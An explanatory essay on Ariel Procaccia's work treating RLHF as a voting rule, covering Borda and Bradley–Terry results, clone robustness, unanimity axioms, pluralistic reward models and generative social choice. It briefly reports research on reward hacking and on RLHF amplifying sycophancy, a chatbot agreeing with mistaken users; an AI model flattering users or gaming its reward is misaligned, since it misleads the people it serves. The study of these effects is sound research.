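# Ariel Procaccia on social choice theory as a foundation for AI alignment

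## Why does Procaccia treat AI alignment as a voting problem?

Ariel Procaccia is a professor of computer science at Harvard University and, as he writes on the Foresight Institute's page *Ariel Procaccia*, a visiting researcher at Meta Superintelligence Labs. His field is computational social choice, the study of voting and fair division using mathematics and algorithms, and he co-edited its *Handbook of Computational Social Choice* (2016). The parent discipline, social choice theory, is the mathematical study of how to combine many people's differing preferences into one decision. Researchers in it usually state an axiom, a precise property that a fair or sensible method should have, and then prove which methods have it. In a Harvard interview, *Can AI strengthen democracy and improve collective decision-making?*, Procaccia described his own work similarly: "define fairness precisely, then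 build algorithms that bring that definition to life".

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems act in accordance with human intentions and values. Chatbot developers work on it partly by asking people to judge a model's responses and then training the model on those judgments. Procaccia argues that when these people disagree, the training is a form of voting, with the people as voters, the responses as candidates and the training algorithm as the voting rule. He wants developers to design and test the algorithm as a voting rule. He had already worked, in 2018 and 2019, on systems that learn people's preferences and vote on their behalf. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey Procaccia wrote with five co-authors, gives the fullest statement of his position.

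### From comparisons to a trained model

A language model starts out as a predictor of text, and its developer then has to turn it into something people want to use. Nobody can write down in full what makes a response good, but most people can tell which of two responses is better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these comparisons to train the model. The developer shows a person, called an annotator, a prompt and two responses, and the annotator picks the one they think is better. Thousands of these choices make up the data.

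Next the developer fits a reward model, a function that gives each response a single score. Getting from choices to scores takes an assumption about how the two relate, and the standard one is the Bradley–Terry model. It puts the chance that an annotator prefers response y to response z at

P(y preferred to z) = σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

and r is the score. Only the difference counts. Equal scores mean a coin toss, a lead of 1 means a 73% chance and a lead of 2 an 88% chance. The developer adjusts the reward model until the choices in the data are as probable as possible, which comes to the same thing as minimising the sum, over all comparisons, of

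log(1 + e^(−(r(winner) − r(loser)))).

A comparison adds almost nothing to this sum if the scores get it right by a wide margin, and roughly the size of the error if they get it badly wrong.

In the last step, the developer trains the language model to maximize its responses' scores minus a penalty for departing from the original model. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. A parameter β sets the weight of the scores relative to the penalty. In the ideal case, a response's new probability is proportional to its old probability times e^(β·r), where r is its score. When β is 10, scoring 0.2 higher than another response multiplies a response's odds against it by about seven, so small errors in the scores can cause large changes in what users see.

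### A voting rule nobody chose

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that each response has one true score and that annotators disagree because they judge it with some error. Halpern and colleagues accept that this has worked well on tasks where annotators largely agree. The assumption fails when annotators differ in values. If some want a frank answer to a question about drug doses and others want a referral to a doctor, there is no common score to estimate. The fitting procedure still gives each response a single score, and the scores either favour one group or split the difference. This is a collective decision, which the developer may not have noticed making. A low training loss does not show whether the decision was a good one, since it only means that the scores fit the data about as well as a single set of scores can.

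If the developer had unlimited comparisons of every pair of responses to a prompt and could give each response any score, the fitted reward would rank the responses exactly by their Borda scores, as the voting rule Borda count does. A response's Borda score is the share of comparisons it wins, averaged over the other responses and all annotators. Jean-Charles de Borda proposed an equivalent points system for elections in the eighteenth century.

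The proof is short. At the minimum of the loss, a small change in any one score must leave the loss unchanged to first order. Written out for a response y, that condition is

Borda(y) = average over candidates z of σ(r(y) − r(z)).

The left side is the rate at which y actually wins, and the right side is the rate the fitted scores predict. The right side is the same increasing function of r(y) for every response, so a response with a higher Borda score has a higher reward, and vice versa.

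Procaccia and his co-authors do not claim to have discovered the theorem. Halpern and colleagues trace the key equation to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on scoring tournaments, and also find it in Bradley and Terry's 1952 work. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell restated the result for RLHF in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023). Others now take it as a starting point too. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), for example, treats every objective for learning from preferences as an implicit rule for collective decisions.

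In a small example of the theorem, four of ten annotators rank response A above B above C, three rank B above C above A, and three rank C above A above B. A beats B by seven votes to three but loses to C by six to four, so its average win rate is 0.55. The rate is 0.50 for B and 0.45 for C. Bradley–Terry scores fitted to these votes are about 0.13 for A, 0 for B and −0.13 for C, so A wins. These scores predict that A would beat C in 57% of comparisons, although six of the ten annotators prefer C. Scores on a single scale cannot represent the cycle in the majority preferences (A over B, B over C, C over A).

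Under Borda, a response does well if it is broadly acceptable, even if it is nobody's favourite, while a response that many love and many hate tends to do badly. That can appeal to the maker of a product with a very mixed public. Halpern and colleagues relay the classic complaint that the rule rewards blandness. It can also overrule a majority. In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) imagine five people choosing a colour. Two rank red above green above blue, and three rank blue above red above green. With two points for a first place and one for a second, red gets seven points and blue six, so red wins even though three of the five put blue first.

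Borda also takes little account of how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a hypothetical chatbot for college applicants whose users are mostly well off. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention it less. The gain to the majority is slight and the loss to the poorer students is severe. (They add that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous as well.)

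A developer can't reliably estimate the average of what everyone wants from comparisons, because they don't contain enough information. Suppose half the annotators are indifferent between two responses and the other half prefer the first by a margin of 10 on the reward scale. The first response wins about 75% of the time. If the margin rises to 1,000, it still wins about 75% of the time, even though the average reward gap has grown a hundredfold. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) proves that even with two annotators and unlimited data, no algorithm comes close to the average reward for every possible population, so some rule for settling disagreements has to come from outside the data.

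The Borda theorem describes an ideal case, and real pipelines depart from it. Many developers send a pair to several annotators and keep only the majority's choice. Halpern and colleagues note that a Bradley–Terry fit to such labels follows a different rule, Copeland's, which ranks responses by the number of head-to-head majorities they win. In the example of the ten annotators, Copeland's rule gives a three-way tie. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a more favourable result by Jiancong Xiao and colleagues, that RLHF does respect pairwise majorities when a single evaluator labels each comparison. Whether RLHF ignores majorities therefore depends on how the developer collects the labels. This helps Procaccia's case, because a decision about data cleaning can change which response wins, and hardly anyone would think of it as a decision about voting.

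### Near-copies of a response

Borda scores depend on the list of candidates as well as on opinions. In the example with ten annotators, we can add a near-copy of C, the same answer with a few words changed. Nobody changes their mind, and the annotators split evenly between the two copies. A now loses to both copies, and B beats both.

| Response | Win rate with three responses | Win rate with a near-copy of C | Win rate if the copies share one weight |
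|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Copy of C | – | 0.47 | 0.46 |

B overtakes A, and the reward model will now steer users towards B. Voting theorists have worried about such clones since Nicolaus Tideman's work in 1987, but in an ordinary election someone has to run a second, similar candidate. A language model produces them all the time. If it answers the same question fifty times, most of the responses will reword a few answers, in proportions that reflect the model's tendencies more than anybody's preferences.

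Procaccia and colleagues turned the worry into an axiom called robustness to approximate clones. They represent each response as a point in space, with similar responses close together. A training method satisfies the axiom if, for any tolerance δ, there is a distance ε such that when a new response is added within ε of an existing one, the two responses get rewards within δ of each other and no existing reward changes by more than δ. They prove that standard RLHF, which fits a Bradley–Terry model with a small penalty on large scores, violates this axiom.

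They fix this by weighting each response by how unusual it is. A response's weight is the chance that it is the nearest response in the data to a point picked at random from the space of all possible responses. In their illustration, three responses at corners of a unit square have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. When a fourth is added right beside the third, that pair has a combined weight of 0.42 and the other two have 0.34 and 0.24, so little changes overall. Each comparison then counts in the loss in proportion to the product of its two responses' weights. The resulting method is robust to approximate clones, provided that annotators' rewards change smoothly with distance. The last column of the table applies the same idea to the ten annotators, assuming A, B and C started with equal weights. The copies share C's weight, and A leads again.

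They also tested it on the prompt "Describe Paris". OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini wrote the descriptions and simulated three types of annotators, who valued food, art and romance to different degrees. With the standard method, descriptions centred on romance had the highest average reward at first, but descriptions centred on art did after the experimenters added near-copies to the data. With the weighted method, the averages hardly changed. This is modest evidence, since the annotators were simulated and the experimenters added the near-copies deliberately. Procaccia and colleagues draw no conclusion about how common the problem is in practice. The theorem also assumes many comparisons for every pair of responses, whereas in real data a response may appear in just one comparison.

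It is harder to define "close." "This dose is safe" and "this dose is not safe" share nearly all their words, so a crude measure of similarity would treat them as copies. The smoothness assumption would then fail, and the guarantee would no longer hold. Halpern and colleagues concede that their invariance holds only relative to a chosen geometry. The developer therefore no longer has to hunt for duplicates but does have to decide when two responses count as the same answer, which can be as contestable as the decision it replaces.

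### The wider case

Procaccia and colleagues credit the suggestion that clones matter for chatbots to Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*. This position paper makes the general case and proves no new theorems. Vincent Conitzer is another of the Handbook's editors. The paper's most telling example is a set of 23 ballots over three options. Borda count elects C, instant runoff elects A, and ranked pairs, another well-known method, elects B. Because the same ballots can produce different winners, telling an AI to "do what people want" is incomplete without a rule for combining their preferences.

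Besides the voting rule, Conitzer and colleagues consider who should provide feedback and whether it should take the form of comparisons, ratings, approvals or free text. Procaccia's work on clones takes the answers to those questions as given. Both papers belong to a wave of similar research. Ge, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2024) counted nine independent attempts to connect social choice with RLHF that appeared between September 2023 and May 2024, while they were working on *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*. Procaccia and his co-authors brought the habit of stating an axiom and then proving that a training method fails it.

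### Objections

Fitting one reward can average out annotators' mistakes, so it might be enough if they disagreed mostly because they were tired or careless. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the learned ranking agrees with the ranking by average utility if people's deviations from the average view follow the same well-behaved random pattern for every response. Whether real disagreement looks like that is an empirical question. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of responses. Annotators diverged on about 39% of the pairs in one and 24% in the other. In samples of these disputes, which could have several causes each, length played a part in 38% and 44%, and errors in the responses in only 14% and 24%. Standard reward models were about as decisive on the disputed pairs as on pairs where people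 agreed.

That is good evidence against treating disagreement as mere noise, but weaker evidence that people's values clash. Much of the disagreement was about length, layout or the meaning of a vague prompt. A vote seems like the wrong way to settle these, since the model could ask what the user meant or learn that this user likes short answers. The argument for voting is strongest where one policy has to serve everyone. Refusals are the obvious case, and people did disagree about them, though less often than about style.

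In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues object to treating annotators' judgments as preferences. An annotator who marks a response as less harmful is judging how well it meets a standard, not reporting a personal taste. Giving all such judgments equal weight can lead to serious errors. If most annotators fail to notice a kind of discrimination, the trained system will reproduce it. Similarly, even if most users say they would enjoy a chatbot that writes out copyrighted stories, it doesn't follow that the chatbot should do so. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead align each system with norms that suit its role and that the affected parties negotiate.

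Procaccia's view can accommodate part of this objection. Negotiating norms among people who disagree is also a collective choice, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list social choice among the theories their programme will need, alongside game theory and bargaining. Some of their proposals, such as a veto for copyright holders or extra weight for the people a harm would affect, are aggregation rules. The rest of the objection is serious, though. A good rule tends to find the right answer if annotators are trying to measure a shared standard, but treats them fairly if they are expressing what they want. These aims can call for different axioms, and a developer can't use a theorem about Borda scores to determine which of the two the annotators are doing.

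Developers also train models on written principles. In Constitutional AI, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2022, people write a list of principles, and a language model replaces human annotators in comparing responses against them. Halpern and colleagues note in a footnote that the voting problem then arises over the principles themselves, because somebody has to choose them and decide what happens when they conflict. Conitzer and colleagues make the same point and quote the method's inventors as saying that they chose their principles "in a fairly ad-hoc way".

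The reply is correct about whose values count, but the mathematics applies less than one might think. A committee drafting a text can argue, trade and give reasons, and the Borda theorem describes none of that. The theorem still applies to conflicts between principles, because Siththaranjan and colleagues derived it for any hidden factor behind a comparison, including the annotator's criterion. They trained one reward model on a mixture of comparisons, some made for helpfulness and some for harmlessness, and tested it on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers. It scored the harmful answer higher in 25% of cases, a balance nobody had chosen. A model trained only on the harmlessness comparisons did so in 4% of cases, but was no better than chance at recognising a helpful response.

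### Where the analogy stops

Elections usually have a short, fixed list of candidates, while the possible responses to a prompt are practically endless. The reward model has to extrapolate from a few comparisons to new responses, new prompts and people who were never asked. That extrapolation can break guarantees that hold in the ideal case, and can even reverse a preference that every annotator shares. In *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, Dai and Fleisig (2024) warn that differences between the two settings affect what the classical theorems mean for RLHF, and Halpern and colleagues make a similar concession.

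Halpern and colleagues point out that a reward model can satisfy every desirable axiom while the chatbot trained on it does not. The voting argument concerns which behaviour to aim for. It does not address whether a trained model will reliably behave that way or instead learn to score well in unintended ways, so a developer who chose the fairest possible voting rule would still have to solve that problem.

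## Which voting principles does training on human feedback break, and what could replace it?

Every standard voting method ranks one candidate above another if all the voters do. Training on human feedback can break even this principle. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Procaccia and five co-authors prove that a reward model fitted in the usual way can score one response above another that every annotator prefers.

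This is consistent with the Borda theorem, because the theorem assumes that the developer can give each response any score. Under that assumption, if everyone prefers response A to response B, A should get the higher reward. Anyone who prefers B to some third response also prefers A to it, so A has the higher Borda score. A real reward model computes its scores from a limited set of parameters, so raising one response's score changes the scores of others, and the rewards can violate unanimity.

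### Linear social choice

Ge and colleagues study the simplest model of this kind. They describe each response by a list of numerical features and allow only rewards that are weighted sums of those features:

r(x) = θ1·x1 + θ2·x2 + … + θd·xd

Developers do something similar when they replace the last layer of a pretrained language model with a single new layer and train it. The features are then the numbers that the model computes just before its output. Many developers also adjust the features during training, so Halpern and colleagues call the linear model a convenient special case in their survey. Each annotator has a private list of weights and ranks the responses by it. The voting rule takes these rankings and must return one that some list of weights can produce. Ge and colleagues named this setting linear social choice. The restriction on the output rules out many rankings. For example,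 if the features of three responses lie on a straight line, no weights can put the middle response first.

The rules are tested against two axioms. Unanimity, also called Pareto efficiency, requires that if every annotator prefers one response to another, the preferred response gets the higher score. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if the majority preferences on all the pairs fit together into a single ranking, and some weights can produce that ranking, the rule returns it.

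The main theorem covers every rule that adds up a penalty ℓ(r(loser) − r(winner)) over all annotators and pairs, then picks the weights with the smallest total. The penalty must be lower than ℓ(0) for some input, and it must be either convex and never decreasing, or strictly convex. The Bradley–Terry penalty meets these conditions, as do most alternatives an engineer would consider. For each such penalty, there is a set of responses and annotators on which the rule breaks both axioms.

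### A worked example

The following example has two features and is simpler than the construction in the paper. Seventy percent of annotators have weights (1, 0.1) and thirty percent have weights (−1, 0.1), so the two groups disagree about the first feature but both slightly like the second. The data contain three equally weighted comparisons.

| Feature difference | Actual vote | Fitted score gap | Predicted vote |
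|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | 70–30 | 0.69 | 67–33 |
| (2, 1) | 70–30 | 0.93 | 72–28 |
| (0, 0.1) | 100–0 | −0.015 | 49.6–50.4 |

The Bradley–Terry fit is θ ≈ (0.54, −0.15). It gives the second feature a negative weight, although every annotator gives it a positive one, so in the unanimous comparison it assigns the lower score to the option that every annotator prefers.

The two contested comparisons cause this. Both have a 70–30 vote, so both require a score gap of about 0.85, but their feature differences vary in size. The gaps are θ1 − θ2 and 2θ1 + θ2, which can be equal and positive only if θ2 is negative. With those two comparisons alone, the fit would be (0.56, −0.28). The unanimous comparison raises θ2, but only weakly, because a change of 1 in θ2 changes its score gap by 0.1.

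A weighted sum could have done better here, since the larger group's own weights, (1, 0.1), put the majority's choice ahead in all three comparisons. The error comes from the fitting, which tries to match the size of every vote as well as its direction.

### A rule based on majority contests

One repair is to penalise the reward model only when it disagrees with a majority, whatever that majority's size. Ge and colleagues show that this secures majority consistency but not unanimity. No linear rule that uses only the winner of each pair can guarantee unanimity. When the majority preferences form a ranking that no weights can produce, the rule has to overturn at least one majority, without any information on whether that majority was 51% of annotators or all of them.

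They therefore give the rule the unanimous preferences as an input. Their method, leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality, first counts how many majority contests each response wins, as Copeland's rule does. It discards any weights that would reverse a unanimous preference. Among the responses that the remaining weights can rank first, it picks the one with the most wins. It keeps that response first and fills each later place in the same way.

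This rule satisfies both axioms and two others: a response that more than half of annotators rank first comes first, and moving the winner up in someone's ranking can't make it lose. The rule fails separability, which requires that if two groups of annotators yield the same ranking separately, they also yield it when combined. It seems hard to satisfy all of these axioms at once. Kemeny's rule, which picks the ranking with the fewest disagreements with the annotators, satisfies separability in the linear setting but not unanimity, and adding unanimity as a constraint breaks separability.

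The computer checks whether a response can take a given place by solving a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem. The number of programs grows with the square of the number of responses. That counts as efficient in theory, but ranking 2,000 responses could require solving about two million programs. The rule also requires data on the majority's choice for every pair and on which preferences are unanimous, while a real annotator sees only a few pairs. Ge and colleagues suggest estimating this information by sampling, or by inferring each annotator's full ranking from a few answers.

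The rule also doesn't fully specify a working system. It determines an order, and many different weights produce the same order. The later stage of RLHF depends on the size of the gaps between scores, which the axioms don't address. Ge and colleagues describe their results as theoretical and did not set out to outperform existing training methods.

### Larger models and better data

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) show in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* that making the reward model more flexible does not guarantee that it satisfies the axioms. Both axioms can still fail when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree d. The counterexample has d(d+1) + 2 responses, which is 8 for degree two and 112 for degree ten. Unanimity can also fail for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width from two upwards, given suitable limits on the parameters. A model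 that can fit any scores to a particular dataset will respect unanimity there, but for each of these fixed classes of model, some dataset makes the model reverse a unanimous preference. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that unanimity can also fail for deeper networks and transformers.

Hollender and Kraiczy also give a reason to care about unanimity even though large groups almost never agree. They treat the written principles in a method like Constitutional AI as the voters. Two or three principles will often agree, and if training violates unanimity, a response can get a higher reward than one that is both more helpful and less toxic.

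Their positive result concerns the data. Contested comparisons penalise large score gaps, so they limit how large the weights can grow. Comparisons with long feature differences, or in directions that occur often, have the most influence within that limit. If the comparisons cover all directions evenly and every difference has the same length, the Bradley–Terry fit respects unanimity, even on pairs absent from the data. (At least two voters must have different directions of preference.)

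The developer can easily equalise lengths by dividing each difference by its length. In the worked example, this changes the fit to about (1.34, 1.32), which predicts a 79% vote for the unanimous choice, although the predicted vote on the first contested comparison falls to nearly 50%. Equal lengths are not enough in general, however. Covering all directions evenly may require new comparisons, and Hollender and Kraiczy leave open how many.

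Training on human feedback violates majority consistency even with ideal data, but they doubt that the principle is desirable here. With two factions of 51% and 49%, it would force the reward to follow the larger faction completely and to switch sides if a few people changed their minds. A developer might reasonably prefer a compromise between the two factions.

### Does it happen on real data?

The results so far rest on constructed cases. The best evidence from real preferences comes from *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026), which uses data from the Habermas Machine, a system that drafts group statements for people who are deliberating. In each of the 2,710 elections in the data, five people ranked four statements written by a language model. Nasipuri and colleagues sampled 500 elections at a time, represented each statement with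 768 features and fitted a linear Bradley–Terry reward. This reward reversed 2.24% of the unanimous preferences and 22.71% of the other majority preferences.

They compared this with a method that searches directly for weights with few reversals. It adds a separate correction to each response's weighted sum, keeping the total correction as small as possible while meeting the axioms. These corrections don't help with new responses, so the method also penalises each comparison that the weights alone would get wrong. Using only the weights, it reversed 0.44% of the unanimous preferences and 1.72% of the others. Total reversals fell from 17.51% to 1.39%.

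So the failure does occur outside constructed cases, though at a low rate for unanimous preferences. Other weights on the same features did much better, so most of the reversals came from the fitting, not the features. But unanimity among only five people is weak, since coin tosses would produce it on one pair in sixteen. Nasipuri and colleagues also counted reversals on the same preferences they used to choose the weights, so the figures do not show that their method would do better on new responses.

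They also work out when a linear reward can meet the axioms. It always can if there are at most one more responses than features and the responses are in general position, meaning that they have no special alignment. With more responses, it may be impossible. Each required preference means that the difference between two responses' features must have a positive score, so any sum of these differences with positive weights must also score above zero. If such a sum is exactly zero, no linear reward can meet the axioms, and Nasipuri and colleagues prove that a suitable reward exists in every other case. They also found an incorrect value in the proof of the 2024 theorem, but it can be corrected and the theorem stands.

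### Keeping the disagreement

A developer could also use several reward models to represent disagreement among annotators instead of settling it with one score. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, propose training a small set of reward models, each with a weight. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the weighted share of models that score the first higher equals the share of annotators who prefer it. If annotators split 60–40, models with 60% of the weight should score the majority's choice higher. If annotators are unanimous, every model in a perfectly calibrated set has to score their choice higher.

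Finding a perfectly calibrated set of models is computationally intractable in general, but an approximate one can be small, since a number of models proportional to 1/ε is enough for an average squared error of ε. Halpern and colleagues build the set one model at a time, training each on the error left by the earlier ones. They tested this on four datasets, three with human annotators and one with simulated ones. Sets of two to four models matched the observed splits better than any single reward model could if it had to pick one side of each pair, and the gains tapered off at around six models.

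The developer can then train a chatbot on each reward model and either show users several answers, let them choose a chatbot, or pick one at random for each request. The method needs several judgments on each pair, not just the majority's choice, but no information about who the annotators are. Halpern and colleagues accept that on highly contested questions, a neutral answer or a refusal may be better than faithfully reflecting the split. They also show how to remove models that reflect extreme views with only a limited loss of calibration.

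### Welfare and limits on harm

Randomising can also reduce the welfare lost by standard training. A maximal lottery picks a response at random, with probabilities set so that no other lottery beats it on average in majority votes. For the ten annotators with cyclic preferences in the previous section, it picks A and C 40% of the time each and B 20%. In work covered by Halpern and colleagues' survey, Paul Gölz, Nika Haghtalab and Kunhe Yang studied the worst-case ratio between the best possible average reward and the average reward a method delivers. They assumed that true rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model, where η measures how reliably annotators pick what they prefer. Without the penalty for departing from the original model, the worst-case ratio for standard training grows at least in proportion to η and at most in proportion to η². When η is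 large and each annotator makes one comparison, the lowest ratio any method can guarantee is about η/2, which maximal lotteries achieve. These worst-case results do not measure how much welfare a typical chatbot loses.

With enough data on each person, a developer can aim at welfare directly. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, written with Michelle Si and Procaccia, again assume that everyone's preferences are weighted sums of fixed features. They summarise a trained model by its impact, a list of numbers with one entry per feature:

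impact = average over the choices it faces of (feature difference) × (chance of picking the first option − ½)

A person's welfare, compared with random choices, is the sum across features of the person's weight multiplied by the model's impact. Welfare is therefore linear in the impact, even though it is a complicated function of the model's parameters. The achievable impacts form a convex shape with flat sides, at least for a finite set of choices, and every impact in its interior corresponds to a model. Maximising average welfare is therefore a linear optimisation problem. Requiring a minimum level of welfare for every person or group only cuts off part of the shape, and the solution is the same as if the people protected by the minimum were given extra weight.

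This approach also makes standard RLHF look better. If the training questions resemble those that come up in use, RLHF gives each person the same expected welfare as letting a randomly drawn annotator decide each question. This can hold even when RLHF reverses a unanimous preference, as in the worked example, where that preference was worth only 0.01 to each annotator and the contested ones about 1 or 2. Such a reversal can reduce welfare only slightly when the features capture everything people care about. If the features miss something important, a tiny difference in them may matter a lot to the people affected.

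Wojtowicz and colleagues tested the approach on human choices about kidney allocation, trolley problems, chatbot responses and the distribution of donated food, for which Procaccia has also helped build a system. In the chatbot data from 2,387 annotators, some people did worse under both standard RLHF and welfare maximisation than they would have under random choices. Limits on harm removed those losses but lowered average welfare, and stricter limits lowered it further. Most of the drop came from protecting a small number of people. The chatbot test reduced each response to 15 features, and Wojtowicz and colleagues do not claim that this is enough in practice. They also leave the question of how much harm is acceptable to governance.

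### When annotators share a bias

A fair method of combining judgments does not correct a bias that the annotators share. Earlier studies found that some forms of sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong, grow after RLHF, and suggested that annotators' liking for agreeable answers might be the reason. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), by Itai Shapira, Gerdus Benadè and Procaccia, analyses this amplification mathematically. The basic mechanism follows from the formula for the ideal trained model, in which a response's probability grows with e^(β·r). A little training makes agreement more common exactly when agreeing answers have a higher average reward than the rest. Suppose a model agrees with a mistaken user 30% of the time, and agreeing answers all score 0.1 higher than the others. With β at 10, training raises the share to 54%, assuming it reaches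 its ideal optimum. The gap in reward could come from the annotators' own taste for agreement. If every annotator prefers the flattering answer, the unanimity axiom requires the reward model to score it higher.

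## How does generative social choice use language models to represent public opinion?

Procaccia applies voting theory to the training of language models in his alignment work, and in generative social choice he uses language models to extend what a vote can cover. Voting theory normally assumes that voters state their preferences among a short, fixed list of options, but many policy questions don't fit that form. The ballot in the 2016 Brexit referendum had two options, so nobody could vote for a compromise between them, even if more people would have backed it. A government can instead ask people for opinions in their own words, but then it has no rule for combining the responses.

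*Generative Social Choice*, a 2023 paper by Fish, Gölz and colleagues, including Procaccia, proposes a process that turns people's written opinions into a slate, a short list of statements intended to represent the whole group. The language model writes statements that nobody had listed in advance and predicts from a person's answers how that person would rate them. An early trial was about how far chatbots should adapt to their users. OpenAI paid for part of the work, and the *Journal of the ACM* published the paper in 2026.

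Nobody can prove much about what a language model will do, so Fish and colleagues first assume that the model answers certain queries perfectly, and prove what a process using those queries achieves. Then they test how well a real model answers the queries. With a better model, the proof stays the same and its assumption becomes more accurate.

### Two queries and a guarantee

The discriminative query, Disc(i, α), returns u_i(α), person i's rating of statement α, which measures how satisfied they would be with it. The generative query, Gen(S, r), returns a new statement that suits part of a group S. Out of all possible statements, it picks the one whose r-th highest rating among the people in S is greatest. When r is 1, only one person has to love the statement, and the others may hate it. When r equals the size of the group, the statement has to satisfy even the least satisfied member, so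 the result is a lowest common denominator.

The guarantee is a kind of proportional representation of opinions, which Fish and colleagues call balanced justified representation. Take n people and a slate of k statements. It must be possible to assign each person to one statement, with n/k people per statement (rounded up or down), so that no group S, statement α and rating level θ meet all three of these conditions:

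- S contains at least n/k people.
- Everyone in S rates α at θ or higher.
- Everyone in S rates their assigned statement below θ.

With 100 people and five statements, a group needs 20 members to be guaranteed representation. If 20 people would all give the same statement a rating of 5, at least one of them must be assigned a statement that he or she rates 5 or higher. The statement they agree on can be anything that anyone could write, which makes the guarantee much stronger than one limited to a fixed list. The guarantee is modest in other ways, since it requires satisfying only one member of the group and doesn't cover a group of 19 like-minded people.

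The equal group sizes keep a slate from misrepresenting how many people hold each view. Suppose 80 people hold one view and 20 hold the opposite view. A slate with one statement for the 80 and four for the 20 fails, because each statement can be assigned to only 20 people, which leaves 60 members of the majority with statements they reject. The same slate would pass if people could all choose their favourite, since everyone would have a statement they agree with.

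### Five statements for a hundred people

The algorithm builds the slate one statement at a time. In the first round, it uses the generative query to find the statement whose 20th-highest rating among all 100 people is as high as possible. It then uses the discriminative query to predict everyone's rating, assigns the 20 people with the highest ratings to the statement, and sets them aside. The second round does the same with the remaining 80, and so on. In the fifth round, only 20 people are left, so the algorithm looks for the statement whose lowest rating among them is as high as possible.

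This meets the guarantee for any group of at least 20 people who would all rate some statement α at θ or higher. The whole group is still present when the algorithm first sets aside any of its members, so α is available and its 20th-highest rating is at least θ. The algorithm chooses a statement whose 20th-highest rating is at least as high and assigns it to the 20 people who rate it highest. The first member of the group to be set aside is one of those 20, and therefore rates the assigned statement at θ or higher.

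A generative query has to take in many people's opinions at once, but a language model can read only a limited amount of text. With 100 people and five statements, no process can guarantee proportional representation if each generative query covers at most 16 people, no matter how many queries it makes. The proof uses contrived opinions, in which every small group has a statement that only its members like. If real opinions have more structure, the algorithm can query a random sample of people. The sample size depends on the complexity of the opinions and on the fourth power of the number of statements, but not on the size of the population, so in principle the process could handle a whole country.

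### The abortion study

In August 2024, Fish and colleagues tried the process on abortion policy. They recruited 100 US residents online, chosen to match the country by gender and by vote in the 2020 presidential election. The participants answered four open questions and summed up their position in three sentences. They also rated how well each of five example statements captured their view, from 0 ("very poorly") to 6 ("exceptionally").

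OpenAI's GPT-4o answered the queries. When Fish and colleagues hid one of a participant's ratings, the model's prediction of it was off by 0.93 points on average. Given two different ratings, the model put them in the right order 86.7% of the time. It did about as well when both ratings were of the same statement, so it wasn't just picking out popular statements. GPT-4o could also write an acceptable statement for a group of people who broadly agreed, but it was poor at finding such groups, so the researchers used a clustering algorithm to find them. They then had GPT-4o write several statements and kept the one with the best predicted ratings.

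The slate had three statements in favour of legal abortion, one against it in most cases, and one that would allow it in cases such as rape or danger to the mother's life. The three favourable statements were nearly interchangeable. This repetition follows from proportionality, though it looks like a defect, because about 60 of the 100 participants held that view and so were due three of the five statements.

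To test the slate, the researchers asked another 100 people, who had no part in writing the statements, to rate them. They then assigned 20 people to each statement so that the average rating was as high as possible. Fifty-four people said their assigned statement captured their view "exceptionally" and 30 said "excellently", which add up to the 84 that others usually quote. Only one person chose a rating below "well".

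The figure shows that five short statements can come close to the views of most people in a new sample, but not that 84 people approved of the whole slate or would accept it as policy. The 20 people assigned to the statement against abortion gave very low ratings to the three statements in favour of it. The researchers also assigned people to statements after seeing the ratings, which makes a high score more likely.

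Most of this result can be achieved without the algorithm. When Fish and colleagues gave GPT-4o all the original answers and simply asked it for five statements, 78 of the same 100 people felt "excellently" or "exceptionally" represented. Americans' views on abortion are familiar, and a model can list them without much help. The algorithm did better on proportionality. The largest group that would have preferred a statement from the other slate, as the guarantee defines preference, had five members for the algorithm's slate and nine for the simple one. Both groups are well short of the 20 members needed for a violation, but nobody can check a slate against every possible statement.

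The algorithm's slate did not include the position that abortion should be allowed in the first trimester and restricted afterwards. About eight of the original participants favoured that position among the five example statements, too few to be entitled to a statement on the slate. The simple slate happened to include a similar position.

### PROSE and imperfect answers

Fixing the number of statements in advance is awkward because a slate may need two statements or twelve. The 2023 proof also fails if the model makes any mistake. Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) address both problems in *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation*. Their system, PROSE (short for Proportional Slate Engine), limits the total number of words in the slate instead of the number of statements. With 80 people and 160 words, each person's share is two words, so a group of 20 can claim a statement of up to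 40 words. PROSE first looks for a statement that would get the highest rating from enough people for their combined shares to cover its length. If it finds none, it lowers the required rating. It needs only some text from each person, not a questionnaire or example ratings.

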